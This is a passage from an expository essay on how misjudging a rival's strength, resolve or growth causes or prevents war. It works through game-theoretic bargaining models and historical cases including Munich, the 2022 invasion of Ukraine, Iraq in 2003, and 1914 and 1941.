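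An obvious objection is that A would make a new offer just before the fighting if the rules of the game allowed it. When B refuses to concede 80, A learns that its rival is strong, and would now much rather settle for 50 than fight a war worth 30. The 2007 article attributed such wars to those rules, and suggested that states with a hotline would call each other and settle.

Slantchev and Tarar answered by adding a third kind of rival. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 against a weak B, 0.5 against a moderately strong one and 0.25 against a very strong one, and A thinks all three equally likely. With war costs of 10 each, these rivals would concede at most 85, 60 and 35 respectively. A does best to ask for 85, which is worth about 47 on average. If B refuses, A knows it isn't weak, but it could still be moderately strong. If A could make one more final demand, it would ask for 60, worth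 37.5 on average, although only 35 would guarantee peace. A can therefore remain optimistic after a single refusal. The example assumes that B doesn't expect the second demand, because a weak B that expected a better offer would have a reason to refuse the first one.

Slantchev and Tarar then tried giving the state satisfied with the status quo an unlimited right to reopen talks. In that version war never occurs, but the satisfied state never concedes anything either, because it can keep what it has by talking forever. Its rival remains worse off than if it fought. They consider this absurd as a description of a crisis and conclude that a useful model must let a dissatisfied state stop talking and attack.

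In their 2019 examples, Fey and Ramsay dropped the rule that both sides must agree to fight. Either country can start a war alone, and each receives half the prize if neither does. Their main example is loosely based on a new weapon such as poison gas. Each country has gas it can use in an attack, has gas masks but no gas, or has neither. The three conditions are equally likely, and a country knows only its own. The table gives the percent chance that the country on the left wins.

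| | Rival has gas | Rival has masks | Rival has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country has gas | 50 | 30 | 90 | 57 |
| Country has masks | 70 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| Country has neither | 10 | 50 | 50 | 37 |

Suppose the prize is 100 and war costs each country 5. Before considering what its rival will do, a country with gas or masks expects about 52 from a war. That is more than the 50 it would get from peace, so it counts as optimistic. A country with neither expects about 32 and counts as pessimistic.

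In the only equilibrium, countries with gas attack and the others don't. A country with masks is optimistic only because it does well against gas. But a rival with gas will attack anyway, so the country's own decision matters only when the rival has masks or nothing. Against either, it has a 50 percent chance of winning and a war would be worth 45, so it keeps the peace. When two countries with masks face each other, both are optimistic, but they settle.

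A country with gas, by contrast, attacks. Its decision matters only when its rival has no gas, and its average chance of winning against such rivals is 60 percent, which makes war worth 55 to it. If the rival has neither gas nor masks, war breaks out even though the rival expected to lose badly. In this example, mutual optimism is neither enough for war nor required for it.

In their other example, described earlier, two sound countries can fight even though both are pessimistic about the war. This can happen when war costs between 5 and 15 percent of the prize. In the equilibrium where every sound country attacks, war breaks out in eight cases out of nine, compared with five out of nine in the gas example, where two of the three kinds of country are optimistic.

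Fey and Ramsay proved two results for all games of this type, at least when each country always acts the same way on the same information. First, if any kind of country in the game is optimistic, every equilibrium has some chance of war. Optimism on one side is enough, because an optimistic country would attack rather than accept complete peace. Second, no equilibrium limits war to cases where both countries are optimistic.

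This second result holds because war is costly. In cases that end peacefully, no country can expect to gain by attacking, or it would have attacked. An optimistic country must therefore expect its gains in the cases that end in war. If both sides were optimistic in every such case, each would expect more from those wars on average than from its settlement, and their combined expectations would exceed 100. But a war over 100 that costs each side 5 leaves only 90, and rational countries that start from the same assumptions can't be wrong about this on average.

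In their 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay also objected to how Slantchev and Tarar use the word "optimism". In the risky-demand game, only B has private information, and the two states count as optimistic by different standards. Fey and Ramsay say mutual optimism requires private information on both sides and, where the states bargain over terms, define it as a case in which the two states' expected values of war add up to more than the prize, leaving no bargaining range.

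The difference shows up in the game above. Suppose A puts the chance that B is weak at 50 percent, and B is strong. A estimates its overall chance of winning at 55 percent, so it expects 45 from a war. B knows it is strong and expects 50. These add up to 95, so a range of settlements still exists, and both sides would prefer a settlement that gives A 48 to fighting. A asks for 80 anyway, because the gamble is worth 55 to it, and war follows. This is a war of mutual optimism under Slantchev and Tarar's definition but not under Fey and Ramsay's. Both definitions apply to a war with a strong B only when A puts the chance of weakness above two-thirds.

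The two pairs of scholars therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They make different assumptions about whether the peace terms are fixed or open to bargaining, whether one side or both have private information, and what a state must believe to count as optimistic. Fey and Ramsay say that adding even a tiny amount of private information on A's side breaks the perfect match between mutual optimism and war. But Slantchev and Tarar's explanation of how war starts doesn't depend on that match. In their account, a state that thinks its rival is probably weak makes a demand that a strong rival refuses. Fey and Ramsay's results don't rule this out, and they too find that one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war.

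Both models also assume that states process information well. Fey and Ramsay show that their result about mutual optimism survives some lapses, such as ignoring bad news, but it still requires the two governments to begin with the same view of how likely each situation is. Governments that start from different views can look at the same evidence and still disagree widely, and each may think the other is wrong. Mutual optimism can then eliminate the bargaining range, as Blainey supposed.

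The historical record seems to fit these stubborn disagreements better than the rational kind. If private information about strength often drove disputes, leaders should become less confident when a rival refuses to back down, since the refusal suggests that the rival knows it is strong. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, though leaders very often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He concluded that the difficulty of judging how a war would go may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. This was one scholar's impression, but it suggests that real governments give up an underestimate more slowly than governments in the models do.

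### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The Sydney Institute calls President Vladimir Putin's expectations in February 2022 a classic example of the optimism Blainey described. Putin called the invasion a "special military operation" and expected it to end within weeks. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine by early April. Putin underestimated how well Ukraine would fight and probably overrated his own army. He also underestimated how long the war would last and so how much it would cost.

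Western governments also overestimated Russia's strength relative to Ukraine's. The American government correctly warned that Russia was about to invade, but many Western officials and analysts expected a quick Russian victory. This is an unusually clear case of governments judging an adversary's intentions better than its capabilities.

If Ukraine's leaders had shared this view, the bargaining model suggests that they would have conceded a great deal to avoid a war they thought hopeless. An error shared by Moscow, Kyiv and the West might have kept the peace on terms very bad for Ukraine. But Western governments weren't being asked to give up Ukrainian territory or independence, so their pessimism could affect the decision for war only indirectly, for example by making them slower to arm Ukraine or making their support look less likely to last. Moscow's own estimate bears much more directly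 on the decision to invade.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference a better estimate might have made. Suppose Moscow valued control of Ukraine at 100, put its chance of success at 0.9 and expected war losses of 10. An invasion would then have seemed worth 80, more than any Ukrainian government was likely to offer. If the true chance was 0.5 and the true losses were 40, the invasion was worth only 10, and Moscow would have done better to accept even a modest concession.

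This calculation assumes that Moscow could tolerate its situation. Jervis argues that states go to war more often because they fear what will happen if they don't fight than because victory attracts them. If Putin believed that Russia was losing Ukraine for good and found this unbearable, he might have accepted poor odds, as Japan's leaders may have done in 1941. Russia's decision to keep fighting after it failed to win quickly is only weak evidence for this view, because a leader who withdraws from a war he started faces humiliation that he could have avoided by staying out.

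There is better evidence that the underestimate shaped the plan. Russia called up its reservists only in September 2022, seven months into the war. A government that expected a long fight would probably have done so before it attacked. With correct estimates, Putin would very likely have rejected the invasion he ordered. He might then have dropped the idea, settled for smaller gains, or waited and prepared a larger force. Jervis warns that such hypothetical questions have no conclusive answers. The choice among these alternatives would have depended on how much Putin was willing to sacrifice for Ukraine, which a correct estimate of its army would not have changed.

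## Overestimating a rival: restraint, bluff and concession

If Putin had overestimated Ukraine's army in 2022 instead of underestimating it, he might not have invaded. Suppose a state holds 30 of a prize worth 100 and could fight for all of it, but would lose 20 in the war whether or not it won. If its true chance of winning is 0.6, an attack is worth 60 minus 20, or 40, which is more than the 30 it already has. If it overestimates its rival and puts its chance at 0.45, an attack seems worth only 25, so it doesn't attack.

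A state can also overestimate how much damage a rival would do. If it judges its chance of winning correctly but expects losses of 35 instead of 20, an attack again seems worth 25. In his early-1980s article *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis used the term "self-deterrence" for cases in which a state fears something it has largely imagined. This fear may make the rival safer even if it has threatened no one.

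This restraint lasts only while the state can tolerate the status quo. If it expects the value of the status quo to fall from 30 to 20, an attack worth 25 looks better than waiting, even though it overestimates the rival. Jervis thinks defending states often miss this kind of pressure. In 1950 China entered the Korean War because its leaders feared that the United States would threaten China after conquering North Korea. American leaders had no such plan and thought this was obvious, so they expected their superior power to keep China out.

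A defender that overestimates its rival may give up something it could have kept. Suppose the attacker in the example has a 0.45 chance of winning, so it would not fight to improve on its 30. The defender, which holds the other 70, thinks the attacker's chance is 0.7. It therefore believes war is worth 50 to the attacker and, if war also costs the defender 20, only 10 to itself. If the attacker demands another 20, the defender will hand it over, but this prevents no war because the attacker was bluffing.

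### German air power and the Munich agreement

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia, and at Munich Britain and France agreed to let him have it. Both governments feared the Luftwaffe, the German air force. *Munich Crisis*, a page on the history website Children in History, reports that France's air minister expected his country's 600 planes to face 6,500 modern German ones. The page accepts this figure, but later counts put the Luftwaffe at only about 3,000 aircraft that year, many not ready to fly.

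British leaders feared throughout the 1930s that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a war. Jervis identifies two errors behind this fear. First, the British overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, so even an accurate count of German bombers would have led to a badly wrong forecast. Almost all the British analyses extrapolated from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study. Second, the British believed that Hitler intended, and was able, to make their cities his main target. In Jervis's account, Germany had built its air force mainly to support ground troops and had no doctrine, plans or aircraft for strategic bombing. He notes that the historian Williamson Murray partly disagrees.

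Germany encouraged the fear by exaggerating its strength, and it treated sending information about its air force abroad as high treason. *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate from the period, criticized the wild misstatements that circulated in place of reliable information, and held that Germany's alleged air superiority had helped to form opinion at the time of Munich. But Jervis thinks British beliefs differed too much from German activities for deception to explain most of the difference.

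He argues that the error survived because it was useful to people on both sides of the policy debate. The Royal Air Force owed its existence as a separate service to the idea that bombing could decide wars. Those who favoured conciliation could cite the estimates as evidence that war would be terribly destructive, and as a reason to spend on aircraft instead of on a large army, which might have tied Britain to France. Opponents of conciliation thought Hitler was highly aggressive and so expected him to build the most effective air force he could. They also wanted the public to support rearmament, and a large German air force was an argument for a large British one.

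If Jervis is right, a better estimate might not have changed what Britain did at Munich, because the policy and the estimate shaped each other. The British and French also had real weaknesses. In *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, Crossland quotes a September 1938 Air Ministry report admitting that home defence and bomber units were not well prepared for war. An article in the online publication E-International Relations agrees that France overestimated the German army and especially its air force, but also points to France's economic crisis and to how little help Britain could send, which would have been little more than two divisions in the first six months. So a French leader who knew the correct number of German aircraft would still have had reasons to avoid war.

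Historians also disagree about whether the delay helped. On 20 September General Hastings Ismay, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, advised the Cabinet in a note reproduced by The National Archives that time favoured Britain and that, if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. A speaker quoted in Papers Past's *Britain's 1939 Defences*, a newspaper report from 1953, also defended the delay. He argued that if Germany had three times as many modern aircraft as Britain in 1938 and each side then added an equal number, the odds against Britain would fall from three to one to two to one. The ratio would improve, but Germany would still lead by the same number of aircraft. The speaker thought Britain would have had no hope of winning the Battle of Britain in 1938.

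An article published by the International Churchill Society (2015) argues the opposite, that defenders of Munich wrongly assume the war would have gone the same way a year earlier, when Germany was far weaker. The objection seems strong against the comparison with the Battle of Britain, because Germany fought that battle after it had conquered France. Jervis describes the bombing of 1940 as improvised, in circumstances that neither side had anticipated.

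According to Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War*, most scholars think Hitler's course made a general war inevitable. If they are right, fear of the Luftwaffe could at most have postponed it. Whether the delay was good for Britain depends on which side gained more from the extra year.

### What an adversary learns from a concession

Levy argues that concessions can lead an adversary to expect more and press harder. In the earlier example, the attacker holds 50 after its successful bluff. Suppose it considers demanding another 20 and can't withdraw the demand once made. It would hold 70 if the defender conceded again, but war is still worth only 25 to it. The demand is worth making if the attacker thinks the chance of a second concession is above about 56 percent. If the first concession raises its estimate above that level, it will make the demand, and war will follow if the defender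 refuses.

A concession can also change the actual balance of power. Suppose the territory the defender first conceded contained its best fortifications, and losing them raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.75. War is now worth 55 to the attacker, more than the 50 it holds. Its next threat is therefore genuine, and the defender's original overestimate has become roughly correct.

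In the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight for Poland. This fits Levy's argument, but doesn't show how much of his doubt came from Munich. Jervis points out that scholars know very little about how governments judge whether a threat is credible. Governments may look at how a state behaved in earlier disputes, or mainly at what it has at stake in the present one. After the American defeat in Vietnam, the Soviet Union took several actions that hurt American interests, but Jervis saw no sharp break from its behavior in the years before. He later added that during the Cold War each superpower suffered surprisingly little from retreats it had considered damaging and dangerous.

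A retreat may even make the next threat more credible. In 1975, shortly after the United States evacuated Indochina, Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*. American leaders were anxious to free it by force to show that they would still defend their other interests. If other states expect this reaction, they may avoid challenging a state that has just backed down. Levy also mentions that a state might underestimate an adversary's hostility and pacify it with conciliatory gestures. So a concession made out of exaggerated fear doesn't always lead to a further demand. Such a concession is most dangerous when it gives the adversary something of military value, or when the adversary wants much more and takes the concession as evidence of how the state will act in the next dispute.

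### Leaving one's strength unknown

A weak state may be able to make a rival overestimate it, to its own advantage, by refusing to show what weapons it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a strong country facing a weak one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The weak country can pay to develop them, but the attempt may fail, and only it knows the result. It then decides whether to let in inspectors, who never make mistakes, before the strong country decides whether to attack.

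Whether doubt protects the weak country depends on how much the strong one wants to attack. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the weapons would inflict losses of 100 on an attacker, and a rival that left an armed country alone would lose 10. The table shows what four kinds of strong country would do if they knew whether the weak country was armed, and what they would do if they could only estimate a 40 percent chance that it was.

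| Value of attacking an unarmed country | Known to be unarmed | Known to be armed | 40 percent chance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| 20 | Attack | No attack | No attack |
| 60 | Attack | No attack | Attack |
| 120 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Baliga and Sjöström call the first kind a dove, the last a hawk and the two in between opportunists. Ambiguity helps an unarmed country when it faces the opportunist in the second row, which would attack if it knew the country had no weapons. It hurts an armed country when it faces the opportunist in the third row, which attacks in the hope of finding no weapons but would be deterred by proof of them.

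Even an armed country may refuse inspections, because proof of its weapons could frighten its rival. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a few weak countries might share their weapons with terrorists, and a country that reveals its weapons may be mistaken for one of these and attacked. They suggest that Israel keeps its nuclear status ambiguous partly to deter attack without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

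The strong country must have some basis for its doubt, as in Meirowitz and Sartori's model of secret arming. Its estimate of 40 percent may therefore be correct on average, even though it is too high for each country that turns out to be unarmed.

Baliga and Sjöström also find, more surprisingly, that ambiguity can reduce the number of armed countries. If a weak country has to reveal its strength, being unarmed exposes it to attack by every opportunist, so it has a strong reason to arm. Doubt about its strength gives it some of the protection of weapons without the expense. The benefit depends on what the weapons cost. If they are so expensive that a weak country wouldn't buy them even when its weakness was visible, ambiguity doesn't reduce arming. If they are very cheap, the country will probably arm in either case, and opportunists do better with inspections. Between these extremes, every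 kind of strong country can be better off not knowing whether the weak country is armed.

A country that bluffs about having weapons must fight without them if a rival attacks anyway. The bluff was not necessarily a mistake, since a hawk or an opportunist would also have attacked if the country had admitted its weakness. It does harm when the rival attacks because it fears the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström mention a "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed country alone but might attack an armed one. Suppose such a rival loses 10 by attacking an unarmed country, 30 by attacking an armed one, 60 by leaving an armed one alone, and nothing by leaving an unarmed one alone. It attacks once it puts the chance of weapons above 25 percent. Iraq's leaders ran this risk before the American-led invasion of 2003 by keeping up doubts about weapons they no longer had.

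Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modelled a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is developing a strong military. Evidence of weakness would reassure the second adversary but tempt the first to attack. Whether the country can keep both uncertain about its strength depends on how hawkish they are and how accurate their intelligence is.

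### When each side can destroy the other

Errors in counting weapons matter less once each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. In the first example, lowering the chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.45 was enough to prevent a war. But if the state would lose 1,000 by fighting for a prize worth 100, an attack would not be worthwhile even if victory were certain. A state that miscounts its rival's missiles by half will still hold back, as long as it believes the rival would have enough left after an attack to destroy it.

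Jervis compares such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which any outcome, including surrender, is better than war. Suppose a state gains 40 if it stands firm and its rival yields, loses 40 if it yields and the rival stands firm, and gets nothing if both yield. If both stand firm, each loses 1,000. The state should stand firm only if it is more than 96 percent sure that the rival will yield. If it thought the rival's weapons could do twice as much damage, it would need to be 98 percent sure. So even a huge error about capability hardly changes the decision. But a state that is 99 percent sure its rival will yield, when the true chance is 50 percent, will unknowingly take an enormous risk.

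This is why Jervis thinks the remaining danger lies mostly in misjudged resolve and commitment. A state that still has freedom of action can back down at the last moment, so war requires at least one side to have committed itself irrevocably to a false belief. States commit themselves to convince a rival that it must retreat, but the rival may not understand this. Before the Spanish-American War of 1898, President William McKinley gave a speech that included what he thought was a strong warning of military intervention in Cuba. The Spanish passed quickly over the warning and concentrated on other parts of the speech because they were more worried about American aid to the Cuban rebels.

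Making a commitment can also change a state's own beliefs. Leaders who have staked a lot on a territory may come to value it more and persuade themselves that the other side will give way. Jervis adds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Many would rather accept a 20 percent chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain, although the gamble costs slightly more on average. A leader who has just suffered a setback may likewise gamble to reverse it, surprising a rival that expected him to accept the loss.

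Some governments deliberately leave their commitments unclear. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models American policy towards Taiwan and finds that ambiguity can lead China to hold back as if the United States would defend the island, and Taiwan to prepare as if it would not. This works only if each government plans for the American decision it would like least. If China became confident that the United States would stay out, it might attack and end up in a war with the United States that neither power wanted.

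Overestimating a rival's capabilities can still affect how a state behaves short of war. In the early 1980s some Americans feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. Jervis objected that such an attack would require a coordinated salvo of hundreds of missiles, all working as well in war as they had on test ranges. He thought the danger was probably mythical, but that leaders who believed in it might avoid confrontations and so give the Soviet Union an advantage beyond what its actual capabilities provided.

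Beliefs about capability become dangerous again if leaders conclude that war is unavoidable, because they then have to choose between striking first and being struck first. Even when a rival's missiles are safe from attack, its command and communication systems may not be, and leaders who overestimate what they would gain by destroying those systems may strike. Jervis thought this was the most plausible way for a nuclear war to begin, because each side's belief that war was coming would help cause it.

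## Misjudging how fast a rival is gaining strength

A state may also attack when it faces no immediate danger, because it expects its rival to be much stronger in a few years. Scholars call this preventive war. Leaders considering such a war must estimate both how strong the rival is now and how fast it is gaining strength, and they can get either wrong.

### Why a rising state's promises don't help

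A rising state would often like to placate its rival by promising to keep its later demands modest. But nobody can enforce the promise, and the state will want a better deal once it is stronger. Fearon's 1995 article treats this commitment problem as a separate cause of war from private information, because it can lead to war even between states that agree about everything, including how fast one of them is rising.

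Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. War now is therefore worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to the declining state.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, the rising state will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting. That is 50 if the declining state's chance of winning is still 0.6, and 10 less for every 0.1 that the chance has fallen. Peace is therefore worth at most 150 minus 100 times the expected fall in that chance.

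If the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 0.3, peace is worth up to 120 to it, and the two states can settle. The declining state needs at least 90 in the first period. The rising state can accept this because it would still get 10 now and 80 later, compared with 70 from a war. But if the declining state believes its chance will fall by 0.5, peace seems worth at most 100, so it attacks. It will attack whenever it expects a fall of more than 0.4. Overestimating the rival's growth can therefore cause a war even when the two states agree about the present balance.

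Even with the mistaken belief, both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 115 over the two periods and the rising state 85. But at least 15 of the 115 would have to come in the second period, when the declining state expects to be too weak to demand anything, so it has no reason to trust the offer. The rising state could say that it is growing more slowly than its rival fears, but it would also say this if it were growing fast.

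The declining state has no reason to attack if war is costly enough. If war cost it 20 or more, fighting now would be worth no more than 100, which the rising state could match by giving up the whole prize in the first period. A declining state that underestimates the cost of war may therefore attack when a correct estimate would have stopped it, even if it judges its rival's growth correctly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the problem can arise with any technology that would quickly shift power, including advanced AI.

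### Watching a weapons programme

Nuclear weapons can shift power especially fast, and states have often attacked programmes that might produce them. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, there have been more than ten military strikes, and many of the programmes targeted were "peaceful" and under international safeguards. The attackers often acted on a guess about what a programme might become.

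*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how one state's guesses about another's nuclear progress develop. The other state's programme must pass through two stages to produce a weapon. The observer attacks at once if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, but it receives intelligence about the stage only occasionally. It becomes less suspicious when a report places the programme in the first stage, and more suspicious as time passes without a report.

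Suppose a programme in the first stage has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the second and, once there, a 30 percent chance each year of producing a weapon. It can do both in the same year, and an observer would notice a finished weapon. If no weapon has appeared after one year, the observer should put the chance that the programme is in the second stage at 15 percent. That chance rises to 32 percent after three years and 41 percent after five, even though the observer has learned only that no weapon has appeared.

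If the observer attacks once its estimate passes 40 percent, it will attack after five years without a report. In 59 percent of such cases, the programme will still be in its first stage. Bas and Coe call an attack at that stage a "mistaken" war, although the observer's estimate was correct given what it knew.

The observer in the model knows how fast programmes usually advance, but a real government may not. If the observer wrongly believed that a first-stage programme had a 40 percent chance of advancing each year, its estimate would pass 40 percent after only two years. The true chance would then be 25 percent, so three-quarters of its attacks would be mistaken.

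Waiting gives the observer more time at peace and perhaps a reassuring report, but it also gives the programme more time to succeed. In the model, the observer attacks sooner if the expected shift in power grows enough or the cost of war falls enough. Making the programme's second stage easier can even leave a state less likely to get the weapon, because the observer becomes much less willing to wait.

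Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars, but it generally makes war more likely overall because the observer detects more programmes that are close to success. However, when reports are rare and the observer would soon attack if none arrived, better monitoring mostly shows that the programme is still in its first stage. This makes war less likely and gives the programme more time to succeed.

In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal to stop a programme when it is rudimentary or when the observer believes it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse the early deal and continue its programme.

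Historical evidence suggests that governments respond to how close a rival's programme seems to success. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarizes the 2016 article, reports that the chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent in peacetime cases where intelligence put success less than four years away, and 1.9 percent where it was further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed close.

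These figures depend on few actual attacks. Bas and Coe had only American intelligence estimates, so they had to use them for other possible attackers too. A government that already wants to attack may be more willing to accept an alarming estimate, so the correlation doesn't prove that the estimates caused the attacks. Even when a weapon seemed close, attacks were rare. Between 2003 and early 2005, the United States and Israel apparently believed that Iran was within four years of a weapon. Neither attacked, and later in 2005 American intelligence postponed the expected date to 2010 at the earliest.

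### How much evidence an attacker needs

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider why a state would begin a weapons programme that might provoke an attack. In their model, a state pays for new weapons some time before they are ready. If its rival could see every programme from the start, the rival could credibly threaten to attack before the weapons were ready. No state would then waste money on a programme, and peace would last however large the possible shift in power.

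A state is more tempted to start a weapons programme when its rival might not detect the programme, since the state can finish its weapons in secret and reveal them when it is too late for the rival to attack. The rival knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

How much evidence a rival needs before attacking a hostile state depends on how much it would lose by attacking and how much it would lose if that state finished a weapon. Suppose an attack would prevent the weapon, and the rival would lose 15 from the attack or 60 from the weapon. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance that the state has a weapons programme is above 25 percent. If the rival would lose 45 from the attack, the chance must be above 75 percent. If it would lose 15 from the attack and 1,500 from the weapon, a chance just above 1 percent is enough.

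### Iraq in 2003

The ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War barred Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush's administration suspected that Saddam Hussein was developing them anyway, including nuclear weapons. It expected to defeat Iraq easily, as the United States had in 1991, but thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be far harder to deter or overthrow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also feared that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists, and it had less confidence that its intelligence agencies would detect threats in time. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) relates the decision to invade to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treats an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain.

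In September 2002 Saddam agreed to let United Nations inspectors return for the first time in nearly four years, but their results were ambiguous. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. They found no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to make them. The American government had correctly judged that it could defeat Iraq's army, but had badly overestimated how dangerous Iraq was becoming.

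Iraq contributed to the error. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion, Saddam wanted to benefit from strategic ambiguity towards Iran, Israel and audiences at home. He also hoped that Russia or France would oppose an invasion and that, if one came, American casualties would turn public opinion against the war. The political scientist David Lake, who debated the case with Debs and Monteiro, still finds it puzzling that Saddam didn't prove he had disarmed once it was clear that the United States intended to attack. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had been addressing the same audiences for more than a decade, so those audiences can't be the fundamental reason for the war.

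They also disagree about what American leaders believed. Lake thinks everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was sure Iraq was developing the weapons. Debs and Monteiro think officials were unsure, but could neither rule out a programme nor count on detecting a future one in time. If Lake is right, the false belief was the main cause of the war, but if Debs and Monteiro are right, a better estimate might not have prevented it. The evidence available in 2002 didn't justify putting the chance of a programme at zero, and a government following the one percent doctrine would have acted on a small chance.

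The government also misjudged the cost of attacking. Lake argues that it counted removing Saddam as success and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, perhaps deliberately, because a realistic figure would have reduced public support. In the example above, if the cost of an attack rises from 15 to 45, the chance of a programme needed to justify it rises from 25 to 75 percent. A government that put the chance at 60 percent would then hold back, even if its estimate was far too high. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro explain this partly by the damage North Korea could do with conventional weapons.

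They think preventing a nuclear-armed Iraq was the main American motive, but accept that scholars can still debate whether the weapons were the real reason or a useful argument. If Bush mainly wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, accurate intelligence would have weakened his public case without changing his motive. Either way, the overestimate probably contributed to the war, because broad political support in Washington rested on fear of Iraqi weapons.

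### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

The American government in 2003 was optimistic about an immediate war and pessimistic about waiting. This combination can lead to war even when neither error would do so alone. In the two-period example, the declining state attacks when its estimated chance of winning now plus the fall it expects in that chance exceeds 1. The table keeps the war cost at 10 and shows the effect of small errors when the true chance is 0.60 and the true fall is 0.30.

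| Estimated chance of winning now | Expected fall | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 120 | Peace |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 120 | 125 | Peace |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 110 | 112 | Peace |
| 0.65 | 0.38 | 120 | 117 | War |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 140 | 135 | War |

In the last row, the state judges the trend correctly but attacks because it overestimates its chance of winning now. Victory now would secure the prize in both periods, so this overestimate adds twice as much to the value of war as to the value of peace.

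According to Jervis, Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them. German leaders thought they faced a choice between world power and decline, and that a quick victory would soon be out of reach. They were also too optimistic about the immediate war, which all the participants expected to be short.

Jervis doubts that some of the best-known errors of that summer mattered much. Germany expected Britain to stay neutral, but he thinks Germany would probably have fought even if it had known it would face Britain, France and Russia together. Many leaders believed that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage. This belief made war hard to avoid once the crisis was severe, but it may have been neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Germany's fear of the future came only partly from a mistaken belief in the power of the offensive,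 so a preventive war might have broken out even if nobody had felt pressure to strike first.

The error about the war's length and cost probably mattered more, since Jervis thinks the governments would have made concessions if they had foreseen them. This fits the two-period example, in which a high enough cost of war prevents an attack no matter how fast the rival is rising.

It's harder to say whether Germany was wrong about its decline, because the war changed the trends it feared. Jervis thinks leading powers often exaggerate how far one loss will lead to others. The United States fought in Vietnam partly because it expected defeat to spread Communist influence across Southeast Asia and destroy confidence in American resolve. In his view, neither happened after it lost. He notes that other states usually resist a growing power, and that leading powers often underestimate this resistance.

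Japan in 1941 shows that a state may attack without expecting good odds. Its conflict with the United States had grown throughout the 1930s, mainly over China. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders overrated their chances, but they also thought waiting would weaken their position, and Jervis thinks they might have attacked anyway rather than give up their domination of China.

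The same reasoning applies in the two-period example if the rival offers very little. Suppose a state has only a 0.3 chance of winning now, so war is worth 50. Under peace, its rival will leave it 20 in the first period and nothing in the second, when the state will be too weak to demand anything. Peace is then worth 20, so the state attacks even though it expects to lose. A more accurate estimate of the rival's strength would prevent the attack only if it put the state's chance of winning below 0.15.

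Japan's fear of decline was also reasonable, since it depended on imported oil and faced a rival with a much larger economy. Jervis thinks the threats Japan and the United States made mostly revealed that their goals were incompatible, and that the two countries did not drift into war through misunderstanding. A better American offer might have prevented the attack, but it would have had to leave Japan dominant in China, and the United States preferred to fight.

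### Missing a rival's rise

A state that underestimates its rival's growth may keep a peace it would have broken if it had known the truth. Suppose the declining state in the first example expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.1, when it will actually fall by 0.5. The state accepts 70 in the first period because it expects to get 40 in the second, but it then gets nothing. The error prevents a war, but it leaves the declining state with 70 instead of the 110 it could have expected from fighting, while the rising state gets 130 instead of 70.

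The peace may also be temporary. If the declining state still believes in the second period that it would have an even chance of winning, it will fight rather than give up the whole prize, even though its true chance is now only 0.1. Because it missed the rival's rise, it did not fight earlier, when it would probably have won.

Soon after Hitler took power in 1933, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could. Military officials generally disagreed. Vansittart proved right about Hitler, although Jervis isn't sure that he had better evidence or reasoning than they did. The military officials' error was mainly about intentions, but it led to a bad forecast of strength, as American errors about Soviet plans did in the 1950s. Jervis thinks an early war against Germany could have been relatively quick and easy to win.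 But a successful preventive war removes the best evidence that it was necessary, and he adds that the peace afterwards might have been hard to manage, especially if the Germans and others still had a more benign view of Hitler.

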